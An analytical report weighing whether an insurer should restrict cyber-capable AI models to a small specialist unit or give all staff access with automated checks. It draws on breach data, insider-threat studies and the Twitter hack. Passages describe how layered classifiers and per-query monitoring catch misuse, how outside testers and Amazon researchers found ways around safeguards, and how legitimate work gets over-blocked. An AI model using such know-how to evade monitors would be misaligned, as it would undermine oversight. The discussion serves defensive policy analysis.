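Say there are *N* employees, of whom *n* are in the unit, and each has a yearly chance *p* of attempting misuse. The unit wrongly approves a share *a* of malicious requests, and the automated checks under broad access miss a share *m* of attempts. The unit then leads to *p* × [*n* + *a*(*N* − *n*)] misuses a year, and broad access leads to *p* × *N* × *m*. These are equal when

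*m* = [*n* + *a*(*N* − *n*)] / *N*

The comparison doesn't depend on the chance that a person attempts misuse, because that chance affects both arrangements equally. This helps, because it is the number people are least likely to know. It still matters for deciding whether the insurer needs the unit at all. If the chance were one in ten million, either arrangement would be fine, and the money spent on the unit's salaries would be wasted.

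The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected misuses a year with the unit | Broad access does equally well if its checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 11% |
| The unit has 8 members instead of 75 | 0.051 | 10% |
| Everyone is ten times as likely to attempt misuse | 0.57 | 11% |
| Only unit members are ten times as likely | 0.12 | 22% |
| The unit wrongly approves 1% of malicious requests | 0.012 | 2.5% |
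| The unit wrongly approves 50% of them | 0.25 | 51% |
| Nine in ten would-be misusers don't dare send a request | 0.012 | 2.5% |
| The unit takes no requests at all | 0.0075 | 1.5% |

Cutting the unit from 75 people to eight prevents only about one misuse every 165 years, so its size barely matters here. The reviewers' error rate matters much more. When the unit is small compared with the workforce, the formula is close to *m* = *a*, so the unit does better than the automated checks if its reviewers approve a smaller share of malicious requests than the checks let through.

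This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, which is only about limiting the number of users. Once the unit takes requests, the case for it depends mainly on how well it reviews them. An insurer that picks eight excellent people, then gives them 40 requests a day and no time to read them, could easily end up in the 50% row. It could get down to 0.0075 by refusing every request, but then the programmer worried about her payment code would get no help.

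The example leaves out some things that favour the unit. A programmer may be willing to type a request into a machine that he would never make to a colleague under his own name, and the table shows how much difference that could make. He can also try the machine more than once. If the checks miss 11% of attempts and each try is independent, he has a 44% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. A person would probably notice the repetition by the second strange request. Good automated checks can also catch repeated attempts by counting blocked prompts and suspending the account, but the insurer has to set that up.

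The chance that unit members will misuse the model weakens the case for the unit, and the table may make the unit look safer than it is. Gatekeepers can themselves be dangerous. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The example also counts every misuse as equally bad, though a professional attacker with a restricted model could presumably do far more damage than a claims clerk.

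The least fair assumption is that the insurer must choose between reviewers and automated checks, when it can use both. Suppose each misses 10%. Broad access with the checks alone then leads to 0.05 misuses a year. If the insurer adds the unit, and the reviewers and the checks make unrelated mistakes, the number falls to about 0.006, roughly a ninth as many. But if the same cleverly worded requests fool both, the number stays at 0.05. The true number is presumably somewhere in between, and it should be closer to the lower figure when the reviewers have information that the software lacks, such as which servers the company owns.

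The checks may also be weak on restricted models. Approved users are allowed to ask these models for attacks, so the remaining software can't block a request just because it is for one. That could make a miss rate of 11% hard to reach. The rate might be easy to reach on a model with the ordinary safeguards, but then the insurer has little reason to set up a gate.

### Giving staff the result instead of the model

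Any restriction strong enough to stop misuse is likely to stop some good uses too. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and argue that restrictions on capabilities make most sense when misuse would do especially serious harm, other measures work poorly by themselves, and the restriction can be targeted. A unit that only shuts people out is badly targeted, because it blocks a programmer who wants to fix her code as firmly as one who wants to rob the company.

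One way to improve the targeting is to give everyone the model's useful products but not access to the model itself. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders an advantage in cybersecurity, recommends a version of this for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would broadly give their users the offensive power of a nation-state. Developers would deny access by default and admit only a select few defenders. Because this would deprive most other defenders of the benefits, the report suggests that developers also release weaker tools derived from the model. In one of its schemes, a very small number of people, perhaps at a government agency, operate the full system and use it to test other organizations' defences as a service. The insurer would then learn where it was vulnerable without anyone on its staff, including the eight attackers, prompting the model.

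Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) makes a similar argument. It says that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful ends. Anthropic considers the risk much lower when users can receive only particular outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. It gives no measurements, and it had an interest in the conclusion because it was announcing products that work this way. The reasoning is still plausible, because getting a model's help with a crime usually takes some back and forth, in which the user asks, gets refused, rephrases, and then asks for help when the attack doesn't run. Someone who receives only a list of patches can't do this.

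Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in a company's own code, best illustrates this. An employee connects up to eight code repositories, where programmers keep their work. The system reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. It then runs a deep scan, which takes minutes or hours, and checks its findings before showing them. Each finding includes the flaw's location, its severity and a suggested fix. The system then keeps scanning as the code changes.

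A Mythos model does the scanning, but users receive the findings "without direct model access", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. Programmers who want help writing a fix can open the finding in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which uses the models their company already has. A human has to approve every patch. Companies need an Enterprise plan to run these scans but, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, don't need approval under the Cyber Verification Program. The Mythos scans work only in Anthropic's hosted application, and the separate plug-in for Claude Code uses the customer's ordinary models.

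This considerably weakens the trade-off for the insurer. All 600 programmers could have a Mythos model check their code for flaws without waiting for one of eight busy colleagues, and none of them would be able to prompt the model. The software restricts use in place of the gatekeeping unit by accepting only one kind of request.

Still, users can influence what the scanner flags by editing the threat model and adding documents about their systems. This text works somewhat like a prompt, so Anthropic has to make sure that nobody can use it to divert the model to other tasks.

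Findings also need checking. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes Nikos Baxevanis, a security engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, whose team had used AI to search for flaws in Ethereum's software. Baxevanis was surprised by how much more of the work went into separating real flaws from plausible false ones than into finding them. A common way to check a flaw is to write an attack and see if it works. A programmer who has only the report can't ask the Mythos model to write one, so the harder cases will probably go to the insurer's attackers anyway.

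### Managed services, constrained products and unconstrained products

Anthropic sorts the services and products that security firms offer their own customers by how close the customer gets to the model.

In a *managed service*, a security firm's staff operate the model, and the customer gets only finished, reviewed work.

In a *constrained product*, the customer uses a tool that the firm built on the model, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. For example, a security scanner with a start button and a few settings might return a list of suggested patches, but the customer would have no way to ask it for an attack.

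An *unconstrained product* is any other product that customers use, including any tool that lets them write their own instructions to the model. Such a tool gives customers direct access to the model through another company's website.

Anthropic has opened these routes one at a time, starting with the most cautious. In October 2026, it was taking applications only for managed services. By early December, it was also accepting constrained products, but only for defensive work under Defense Access and with data retention switched on. Unconstrained products were still unavailable. A firm needs separate approval for each service or product, and a named company officer has to sign off. A firm that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

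These rules apply to firms with outside customers. The insurer's existing approval covers its attackers testing its own code at a programmer's request, because that is internal use. But the categories still describe its options fairly well. Its eight attackers could run something like a managed service for their colleagues, and a scanner could handle routine requests as a constrained product does. For the insurer too, reviewers in a managed service can catch things that a product's designers never thought of, while a constrained product avoids the risk of reviewers getting tired or doing favours for friends.

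### A precedent in patient records

Medical researchers in England already use a large results-only system. OpenSAFELY, built at the University of Oxford, lets them analyse family doctors' patient records but not browse them.

A researcher writes her analysis on her own computer, using invented data with the same structure as the real data. Once the code works, she submits it, and OpenSAFELY runs it automatically inside the data centre where the records are stored. She then sees tables and graphs in a secure viewer. If she wants to take any of them out, perhaps for a paper, two trained checkers make sure that the files couldn't identify a patient. Each checker marks each file as approved, approved subject to a change, or rejected, and no file leaves until both approve it. Checkers have to pass an exam and, like the researcher, they don't see the raw records. Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY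 works* (2025) notes that many outputs are never released.

OpenSAFELY's designers rejected the simpler option of removing patients' names and letting researchers browse the records, because someone could still find a celebrity's whole medical history by searching for facts that are already public, such as the date of a well-known operation. Giving researchers only the results of their analyses makes that kind of search much harder. OpenSAFELY also logs every job in public and publishes the code behind it, so an improper analysis would be visible to anyone who looked.

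By December 2024, OpenSAFELY covered 58 million patient records, and 32 organizations had used it for 181 projects and 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). These figures show that people can do serious work without direct access to the sensitive data, though they don't measure how much misuse the system has prevented. OpenSAFELY also has a gatekeeping unit. IEEE Spectrum's *How to Protect Privacy While Mining Millions of Patient Records* reports that a small group of trusted analysts has direct access to the data.

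The insurer could borrow some of this. A programmer might prepare her request with an ordinary model, on a harmless practice copy of her code, so that the unit needs to run the restricted model only once. But the insurer couldn't copy the publicity, because that would mean publishing a running list of its suspected weaknesses. It would also need faster checks. OpenSAFELY completes most of its checks within seven days, which is quick for a study of heart disease but slow when criminals may already be using the flaw.

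The more important difference is in what the checkers look for. A medical researcher wants to know about thousands of patients together, and the danger lies in details about individual patients, so the checkers can remove those details and leave the useful part almost intact. In a report on a software flaw, the same sentence is often both useful and dangerous, so removing it makes the report less useful.

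### Misusing a finished result

Suppose a programmer with a grudge opens the latest scan of the insurer's payment system. It reports a critical flaw, which in Claude Security means roughly that anyone on the internet could read and change data without logging in. He has never prompted the Mythos model, but the finding includes the exact lines of code and a section called "How the attack works". Because he writes software for a living, he may not need any more help to exploit the flaw.

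This is a good objection, and trimming the report can't remove it. A programmer can't fix a flaw without knowing where it is, and she will have trouble judging a fix if she doesn't know what an attacker would do. Even a patch without any explanation reveals roughly where the problem was to someone who compares the old code with the new.

But the grudge-holder still has much less than he would with direct access. He didn't choose the target, and the model won't write the attack or debug it when it fails. His information also stops being useful once somebody fixes the flaw, and the report is meant to get it fixed. If only one in five wrongly approved requests in the earlier calculation produces a result that someone could use for serious harm, the expected number of misuses falls from 0.057 to about 0.017 a year, and the checks under broad access would have to miss no more than 3.5% to do equally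 well. The one-in-five figure is invented, like the other numbers, but the direction of the change is probably right for software, and the effect is much larger than that of shrinking the unit.

The insurer can improve these odds by deciding who sees the findings, as well as who can prompt the model. A list of unfixed critical flaws deserves about as much protection as the payment system's code, and arguably more. In Claude Security, a member can share a project with a few named colleagues or with the whole organization. If the project's owner leaves the company, the project passes to someone else, who can then see its findings even for code they aren't allowed to open.

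Some findings are dangerous to other companies too. Most business software includes open-source components, which anyone may use, and a new flaw in one of them may exist at thousands of other firms. Anthropic allows customers to scan only code that they own and have the right to scan, and it excludes open-source projects unless they are part of the customer's own codebase. That exception is necessary because a flaw in an open-source component can hurt the insurer as badly as one in its own code. But it also means that a routine scan could show an employee how to break into another company's systems. The system also accepts code from other servers if the user has a password-like token that can read it, so the ban on scanning other people's code depends at least partly on employees obeying it.

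Results-only access is harder to make work in biology. If a scientist asks a model how to change a virus, the answer itself may be dangerous, and it won't become harmless after a patch, as a software exploit can. Keeping the scientist from prompting the model again would slow him down, but he would already have the information. Results-only access may work better for the data behind such models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that approved researchers run their code on secured data about dangerous pathogens and take out only outputs that have been checked for risk.

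Proposals for controlling dangerous answers tend to restrict who may ask for them. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends that models refuse one class of material to almost everyone and reserve another for verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. Even those scientists would face limits on material about the most dangerous pathogens. If a drug company wanted a gatekeeping unit for a model that can answer such questions, it would need reviewers who could recognize a harmful answer before passing it on, and those reviewers would have to read the harmful material themselves.

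## The case for broad direct access with checks on every request

Supporters of broad access would let the insurer's 600 programmers prompt the model themselves and have software check every prompt and answer. They argue that the programmers are defenders too, because they wrote the code and will have to repair it, and that criminals won't wait until the security team has time to help.

A gatekeeping unit could become a bottleneck. Suppose each programmer sends it one request every three weeks, for a total of 40 each working day, and each of the eight members can finish four a day. The unit then falls behind by eight requests a day. After four weeks it has a backlog of 160, and a new request waits a full working week. Handling requests also leaves the eight members no time for their own job, which is to attack the company's systems. Three more members would fix this, unless the programmers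 found the service useful and began sending more requests.

The programmer who wrote the payment code also knows things that the unit doesn't, such as which part nobody has used since 2019. If the model reports a flaw there, she can dismiss it in a minute, while a member of the unit would have to ask her. This could save a lot of time, because sorting real flaws from plausible false ones was most of the work for the Ethereum Foundation's team. But she is a worse judge than the unit of the assumptions she made when she wrote the code, and knowing the code well doesn't mean she can handle a working attack safely.

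In June 2026, many defenders lost access to Anthropic's best models. The US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone on June 12, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It began restoring Mythos to some US organizations two weeks later and reopened Fable on July 1. Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) reports on an open letter in which about 100 security professionals, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, demanded a reversal and complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". They didn't measure the damage, and their complaint is stronger against a ban than against a gatekeeping unit, because a unit would have left the specialists with access.

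### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the best current example of a developer offering one capability both broadly and narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks much of the dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Only approved users can prompt Mythos, which lifts some of those blocks. Anthropic kept the same split for the versions released in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

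Suppose a programmer at the insurer asks Fable to write an attack on the login page she has just finished. Several layers of protection apply:

1. Anthropic has trained the model to decline dangerous requests, so it may refuse by itself.
2. Safety classifiers check the exchange. SC Media describes two stages for Fable 5. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works, and the second uses a classifier.
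3. If the classifiers block the request, a weaker model can answer instead, and the programmer gets a notice. In November 2026, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology.
4. Anthropic keeps the record for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks that someone has spread over many requests. It logs every time an employee reads the data.
5. If the record shows misuse, Anthropic or the insurer can suspend her account.

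To decide what its classifiers should block, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It tries to block all *prohibited* requests, such as those for ransomware. It also expects to block *high-risk dual use*, which includes writing exploits and testing whether someone can break into a system. It allows many requests for *low-risk dual use*, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction of them. It doesn't intend to block *benign* work, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw.

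Anthropic deliberately blocks some fairly harmless requests. It calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more misuse but also frustrates more honest people. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The programmer's request for an attack on her own login page is high-risk dual use, so Fable should block it. The classifiers can't verify who she is or whether she is authorized, so they are meant to block such requests from everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

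The split lets the insurer combine broad access with a gatekeeping unit. All 600 programmers could use Fable, while the eight attackers used Mythos. Since September, the programmers have been able to use Fable to look for flaws in source code more freely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions states that any user can now do this, whereas Fable 5 allowed it only for flaws that other widely available models could find. The remaining dispute is about programmers who then want a working attack to confirm a flaw.

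### Catching a person over many requests

Checks on every request can stop an attacker even if they miss most of his bad requests, because catching one can be enough to ban him. Greenblatt (2024) proposed in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* that automated monitors rate every query to a dangerous model, that human experts read the most suspicious ones, and that the developer ban anyone they find misusing it. Suppose the experts can read only one query in a thousand, and the monitors send them 5% of a skilled attacker's queries. If the attacker needs 100 queries to build a biological weapon, the chance of catching him before he finishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

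This argument is strong when misuse takes many queries. It is much weaker when a few are enough, because someone who needs only five has a 23% chance of being caught. The calculation also assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each query. Someone who finds a way to evade the monitors once may be able to do it every time, although Greenblatt hopes that using several different monitors would make this hard.

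An insider may well need few queries. Greenblatt was thinking of amateurs who want a weapon but lack the expertise to make one. A programmer who wants to rob the insurer already knows its systems and may need help with only one step.

Automated checks still require human reviewers. If the 600 programmers each send 50 prompts a day and the checks flag one in a thousand, reviewers must read 30 prompts a day. That is close to the 32 requests a day that the eight-person unit could handle, but reading a suspicious prompt usually takes less time than running a test, and nobody has to wait for the review.

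The insurer has some advantages over a developer here, because its users are employees with known identities and salaries to lose, whereas a developer's banned customer can try to open another account under a false name. The insurer also needn't start with suspension. One hospital has tested whether a warning is enough to stop staff who look at records they shouldn't.

### How often the checks miss misuse

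Published tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards found few serious failures. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no single method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward such a method in a short early test. Another outside tester sent Fable harmful requests in single messages, such as asking it to plan a cyberattack. Fable complied with none, even when the tester added one of 30 publicly known bypass techniques.

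Then Amazon researchers found a way around some of the safeguards, and their report led to the June export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also tested how much the technique had exposed and found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5.1.

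A miss rate below 1% would be well below the 11% at which broad access did as well as the unit in the earlier example. But the sub-1% figure covers one technique that Anthropic had just trained the classifier to recognize. The miss rate for all misuse in ordinary use is unknown and would be hard to measure, because unnoticed misuse can't be counted.

The tests also leave out the most awkward case for an employer, a dishonest programmer whose request can look exactly like his job. The testers tried to make the model do things it should refuse, but this programmer may not need to trick it. He could ask Fable to look for flaws in the payment code, which Fable 5.1 and later versions allow, and then keep the worst one to himself. A classifier that works perfectly could still let this through, and a human reviewer might do no better if the programmer is responsible for that code.

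The evidence is also mostly about Fable. Checks on Mythos have to be looser, so if the insurer could give it to all 600 programmers, more would depend on the model's own judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. So the good test results support giving programmers Fable much more than they support giving them Mythos.

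### How often the checks block legitimate work

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every session with a block, whether or not the block was a mistake, so it is not a false-positive rate, though people sometimes call it one. Since most users are presumably honest, most of the blocks probably affected honest users.

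The average also includes lawyers and accountants, who rarely mention software flaws, while security staff trigger the safeguards more often. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner whose team found that legitimate security prompts triggered them significantly more than 5% of the time, partly because of ordinary terms such as "impact analysis". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early testing Fable 5 sent his routine work on incident response and forensics to Opus 4.8. These reports come from a few people in the model's first weeks, but they are what one would expect from a wide safety margin.

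Refusals also affect benchmark scores unevenly. On a set of tests by the company Vals AI, counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93% to 56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A company that mostly writes contracts would hardly notice the refusals, while a biology laboratory could find the model nearly useless for some of its work.

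Blocks can affect work unrelated to security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports from Anthropic's figures that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, including tasks with no cyber content.

Anthropic has reduced the blocks quickly, though not steadily. The classifier it added after the Amazon report blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. In biology, Anthropic had knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August it cut those blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 recorded about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity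 and 40% fewer in biology, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

These are changes in the number of blocks, so they don't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic wrote in September that its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and advanced AI development. It didn't list cybersecurity, so the insurer's programmers probably still face more mistaken blocks than most users.

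A mistaken block usually disrupts the programmer's work less than a week's wait in the unit's queue would. She gets an answer from Opus within moments, and can take the few requests that need Mythos to the unit. For most of the 600, the realistic alternative to Fable with some blocks is a weaker model all the time.

### Matching access to the danger

Whether a broad release is sensible depends on how dangerous the capability is, and *Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 report on giving defenders an advantage, offers a way to decide. It describes three approaches:

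- *Promote access* means opening a capability to everyone, or actively encouraging defenders to adopt it. This suits capabilities with low risk.
- *Manage access* means giving defenders more or less of a capability according to how much they need it and how safely they can use it.
- *Deny by default* is the strictest approach, described earlier, which admits only a select few.

To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's cyber skill on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state), with 2 for an apprentice and 4 for an expert. The rating is the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer then assesses how securely the defenders could use the model and how much damage an attack on them would do to others.

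In the report's example of managed access, major operating system makers get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted firms can write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a target they name. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.

The report argues that some defenders should have access to even the most dangerous capabilities. Its main reason is what it calls an "offensive overhang". If developers withhold a capability from defenders, hostile states and criminals may still steal it, build it, or use an open model that is almost as good, and defenders will be less prepared than if they had been using it.

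The report considered promoting access suitable for much of the AI available in 2025. Models have since become far more capable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, which would put it at about level 4 or higher. Under the report's rule, developers should now be selective about who gets that ability in full. But the report also allows developers to lower a model's effective rating with safeguards and then release it more widely, which fairly describes Fable.

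OpenAI gives similar reasons for widening defenders' access. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that restrictions meant to stop harm also hinder honest work. It adds that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight models that anyone can download, will soon be widely available, so defenders should get good tools first. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) adds that many organizations have no security team on duty when news of a flaw breaks on a Friday night.

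OpenAI sells these models, so it profits from wide access. Anthropic's finding that rival models could find the flaws in the Amazon report still gives some support to OpenAI's second reason. OpenAI also doesn't favour broad access regardless of danger. *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 1, OpenAI announced that its coming model Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale, and narrowed access. On the same day, Anthropic let all Fable users search for flaws with the model.

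OpenAI and *Asymmetry by Design* both address which organizations should get access, and neither argument requires giving it to everyone in an approved organization. The Friday-night problem comes closest to requiring that, because an insurer whose eight specialists have gone home for the weekend is in much the same position as a company with no specialists.

### Delay and unsanctioned use

Defenders outside the first group waited months for Mythos. Anthropic gave the first version to selected organizations in April 2026, and about 200 had it by the time Fable came out in June. Companies on Enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 to scan their code from August, but security teams in general couldn't apply to prompt a Mythos model until the autumn. Anthropic says the early restriction also helped, because it gave the first group time to fix critical software before attackers had similar models.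 The insurer wasn't in that group, so it bore a larger share of the harm from waiting than of the benefit.

If Anthropic meets its targets, the insurer would now wait between two days and two weeks for approval, and it would need approval only once. A queue inside the company delays every request, and companies have little reason to publish how long their queues are.

Supporters of broad access also count unsanctioned use by impatient programmers as a drawback of the gate. If such use is common enough, the insurer could have less control than it had before the gate.

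It is hard to tell how much of this unapproved use results from strict rules. If companies with strict rules have more of it, the rules may be driving employees to unapproved tools. But strict rules also make more tools unapproved, so the same behavior could break the rules at one company and be allowed at another. Some companies may also have tightened their rules because they caught staff pasting customer records into a chatbot. A survey that asks people about their habits only once can't separate these explanations. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring software deserve extra suspicion, because those companies gain if the problem looks large.

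Network logs from before and after a rule change would be better evidence, especially if some departments changed earlier than others. The June shutdown could serve as a test, because it was sudden and no employer chose it. If visits to unapproved AI sites rose while Fable was unavailable and fell when it returned, the shutdown was probably the cause. The effect might be small, since staff could still use Opus 4.8 with their employers' approval, but programmers whom a gatekeeping unit denied access to Mythos would have the same alternative.

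Restricting access presumably causes some unsanctioned use, because people with deadlines look for ways around obstacles, but per-request checks are obstacles too. A programmer whose harmless questions keep triggering Fable's classifiers has much the same reason to try another tool as one who is waiting for the gatekeeping unit.

Supporters of the gate reply that unapproved tools are usually weaker than the restricted model, so a programmer who uses one still lacks the most dangerous ability. The difference may be smaller than they suggest. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Pogorelec describes, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known flaws, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards turned off found 81.3%. Mythos seems to be further ahead on the hardest flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws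 that Mythos found. A weaker tool can also leak the company's code.

They also reply that a gate needn't be slow. The unit could approve a programmer in advance for tests on code that she maintains, and send simple requests to a scanner. If half of the 40 daily requests were handled this way, the unit would have 20 left, within its capacity of 32. It could keep someone on call for flaws that criminals are already exploiting, and review those requests afterwards so that programmers don't start marking everything as urgent.

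## How often people with authorized access misuse it

Nobody knows how often employees misuse the access their employers give them. Public data cover only the cases that somebody noticed and reported, and don't show how many people had the same access without misusing it. This matters less for the insurer because the overall rate cancelled out of the earlier comparison between a gatekeeping unit and broad access. A difference in rates between the unit's members and everyone else did not cancel out, and there is a little evidence on that difference. Ordinary staff seem to commit slightly more than half of deliberate misuse, but they far outnumber people with special access, so each person with special access is probably a greater risk than each ordinary employee.

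### What the breach data count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the biggest collections of cases. Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized person. Of 22,624 breaches, 766 (3.4%) involved *privilege misuse*, which mostly means insiders deliberately abusing access they legitimately hold.

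Many of these insiders meant no harm. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the cases, money in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. Verizon's typical example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. If those proportions hold for all 766 breaches, only about 300 involved a worse motive than convenience.

Mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, caused 1,750 breaches, more than twice as many as misuse. Attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 13% of the 19,905 breaches that involved neither misuse nor error, or roughly 2,600 cases, which is also more than misuse caused. This favours a small unit, which has fewer accounts to steal. However, the figures cover all kinds of business systems, and a thief who wants customer records may not want an AI model.

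The share of breaches that involve misuse is a poor guide to how employees behave. It was 8% in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report, 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. The 2025 edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, so about 850 involved misuse. In the next edition, the number of misuse cases fell by about a tenth, and the share halved mainly because other breaches had nearly doubled. The share involving any insider, careless or malicious, fell even more, from 35% in the 2024 edition, as ASIS International reported, to 18% and then 12%. Verizon attributes some of the decline in misuse to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect insiders.

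### Why a share of breaches is not a rate

The 3.4% doesn't measure the chance that an employee will misuse access, or even that a company will suffer from it. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, makes the same point about ransomware, which was present in 48% of breaches, but that doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of being attacked. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, the record was good enough, and it reached one of Verizon's contributors.

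The yearly rate per employee is the number of misusers divided by the number of people with access and by the number of years observed. Verizon's data include only some of the misusers and don't show how many people had access. Suppose the organizations whose cases would reach Verizon employ 10 million people. Then 766 cases a year, with one misuser each, is about 1 in 13,000. If they employ 100 million, it is about 1 in 130,000. If only one case in ten comes to light, both rates are ten times higher. The 1 in 10,000 used in the earlier calculation falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any estimate someone might have picked, so this does little to support it.

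The undetected share could be large. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that capable insiders hide what they do and that the best may never be found. Organizations then mistake a lack of known cases for a lack of risk. Verizon's definition of a breach also leaves out some misuse that should worry the insurer. For example, an employee could use a restricted model to attack a competitor without disclosing any of the insurer's data.

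An average cost per breach doesn't help the insurer estimate how many breaches to expect, let alone how many its own staff will cause. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports such an average from IBM's 2026 survey. The figure is easy to put in a budget request, but IBM also sells security products, so it benefits when breaches look expensive.

### Ordinary staff and specialists

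Verizon knew the job of the person responsible in only 89 of the misuse breaches. In 54% of those, the person was an ordinary user of the company's systems. The others included software developers, system administrators and managers. With so few cases, the true share of ordinary users could be anywhere from about 44% to 64% from sampling error alone.

Ordinary users committed 54% of the misuse, but they are also most of the workforce, so that share alone is a poor guide to how much misuse shutting them out would prevent. If they are 90% of the workforce, the other 10% committed 46% of the misuse, and each developer, administrator or manager was nearly eight times as likely as an ordinary user to misuse access. In the earlier example, a tenfold difference of this kind roughly doubled the expected misuse with a gatekeeping unit.

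This may be because specialists have more to steal, not because they are less honest. An administrator, for example, can reach more data than a receptionist. The insurer still has reason to worry, because specialists with access to a restricted model would face the same temptation.

CERT, a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders sabotaged the computer systems of American organizations in critical sectors. Most of the saboteurs had held technical jobs with administrator or similar access. In CERT's later analysis of such cases, reported in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer.

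CERT started with people who had attacked their employers and looked back at what had happened first, so the 92% is a share of saboteurs and doesn't measure how many demoted employees become saboteurs. At a company of 5,000, perhaps 300 people a year lose their job, miss a promotion or lose an argument with their boss, and in most years none of them attacks the company's computers. The sample also tilts toward technical staff, because sabotaging a computer system takes some skill. Still, it fairly closely matches one of the insurer's worries, a skilled attacker on its own payroll who has just had a terrible performance review.

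### Many people with powerful tools: Twitter in 2020

On July 15, 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Kim Kardashian West and other famous people. They posted messages promising to double any bitcoin that followers sent, and stole more than $118,000. New York's financial regulator investigated because several of the hijacked accounts belonged to cryptocurrency companies it supervises. Cooley (2020) summarizes the regulator's findings in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*.

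The hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to work in the company's IT department, and sent them to a fake login page. They then typed whatever the employees entered there into the real one. Logging in also required each employee to confirm a request, and some did. Four employees gave up their credentials this way. The hackers could then reach internal tools that let them take over any user's account, according to the regulator's report as quoted by Law Street Media's *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Releases Report On High-Profile Twitter Hack*.

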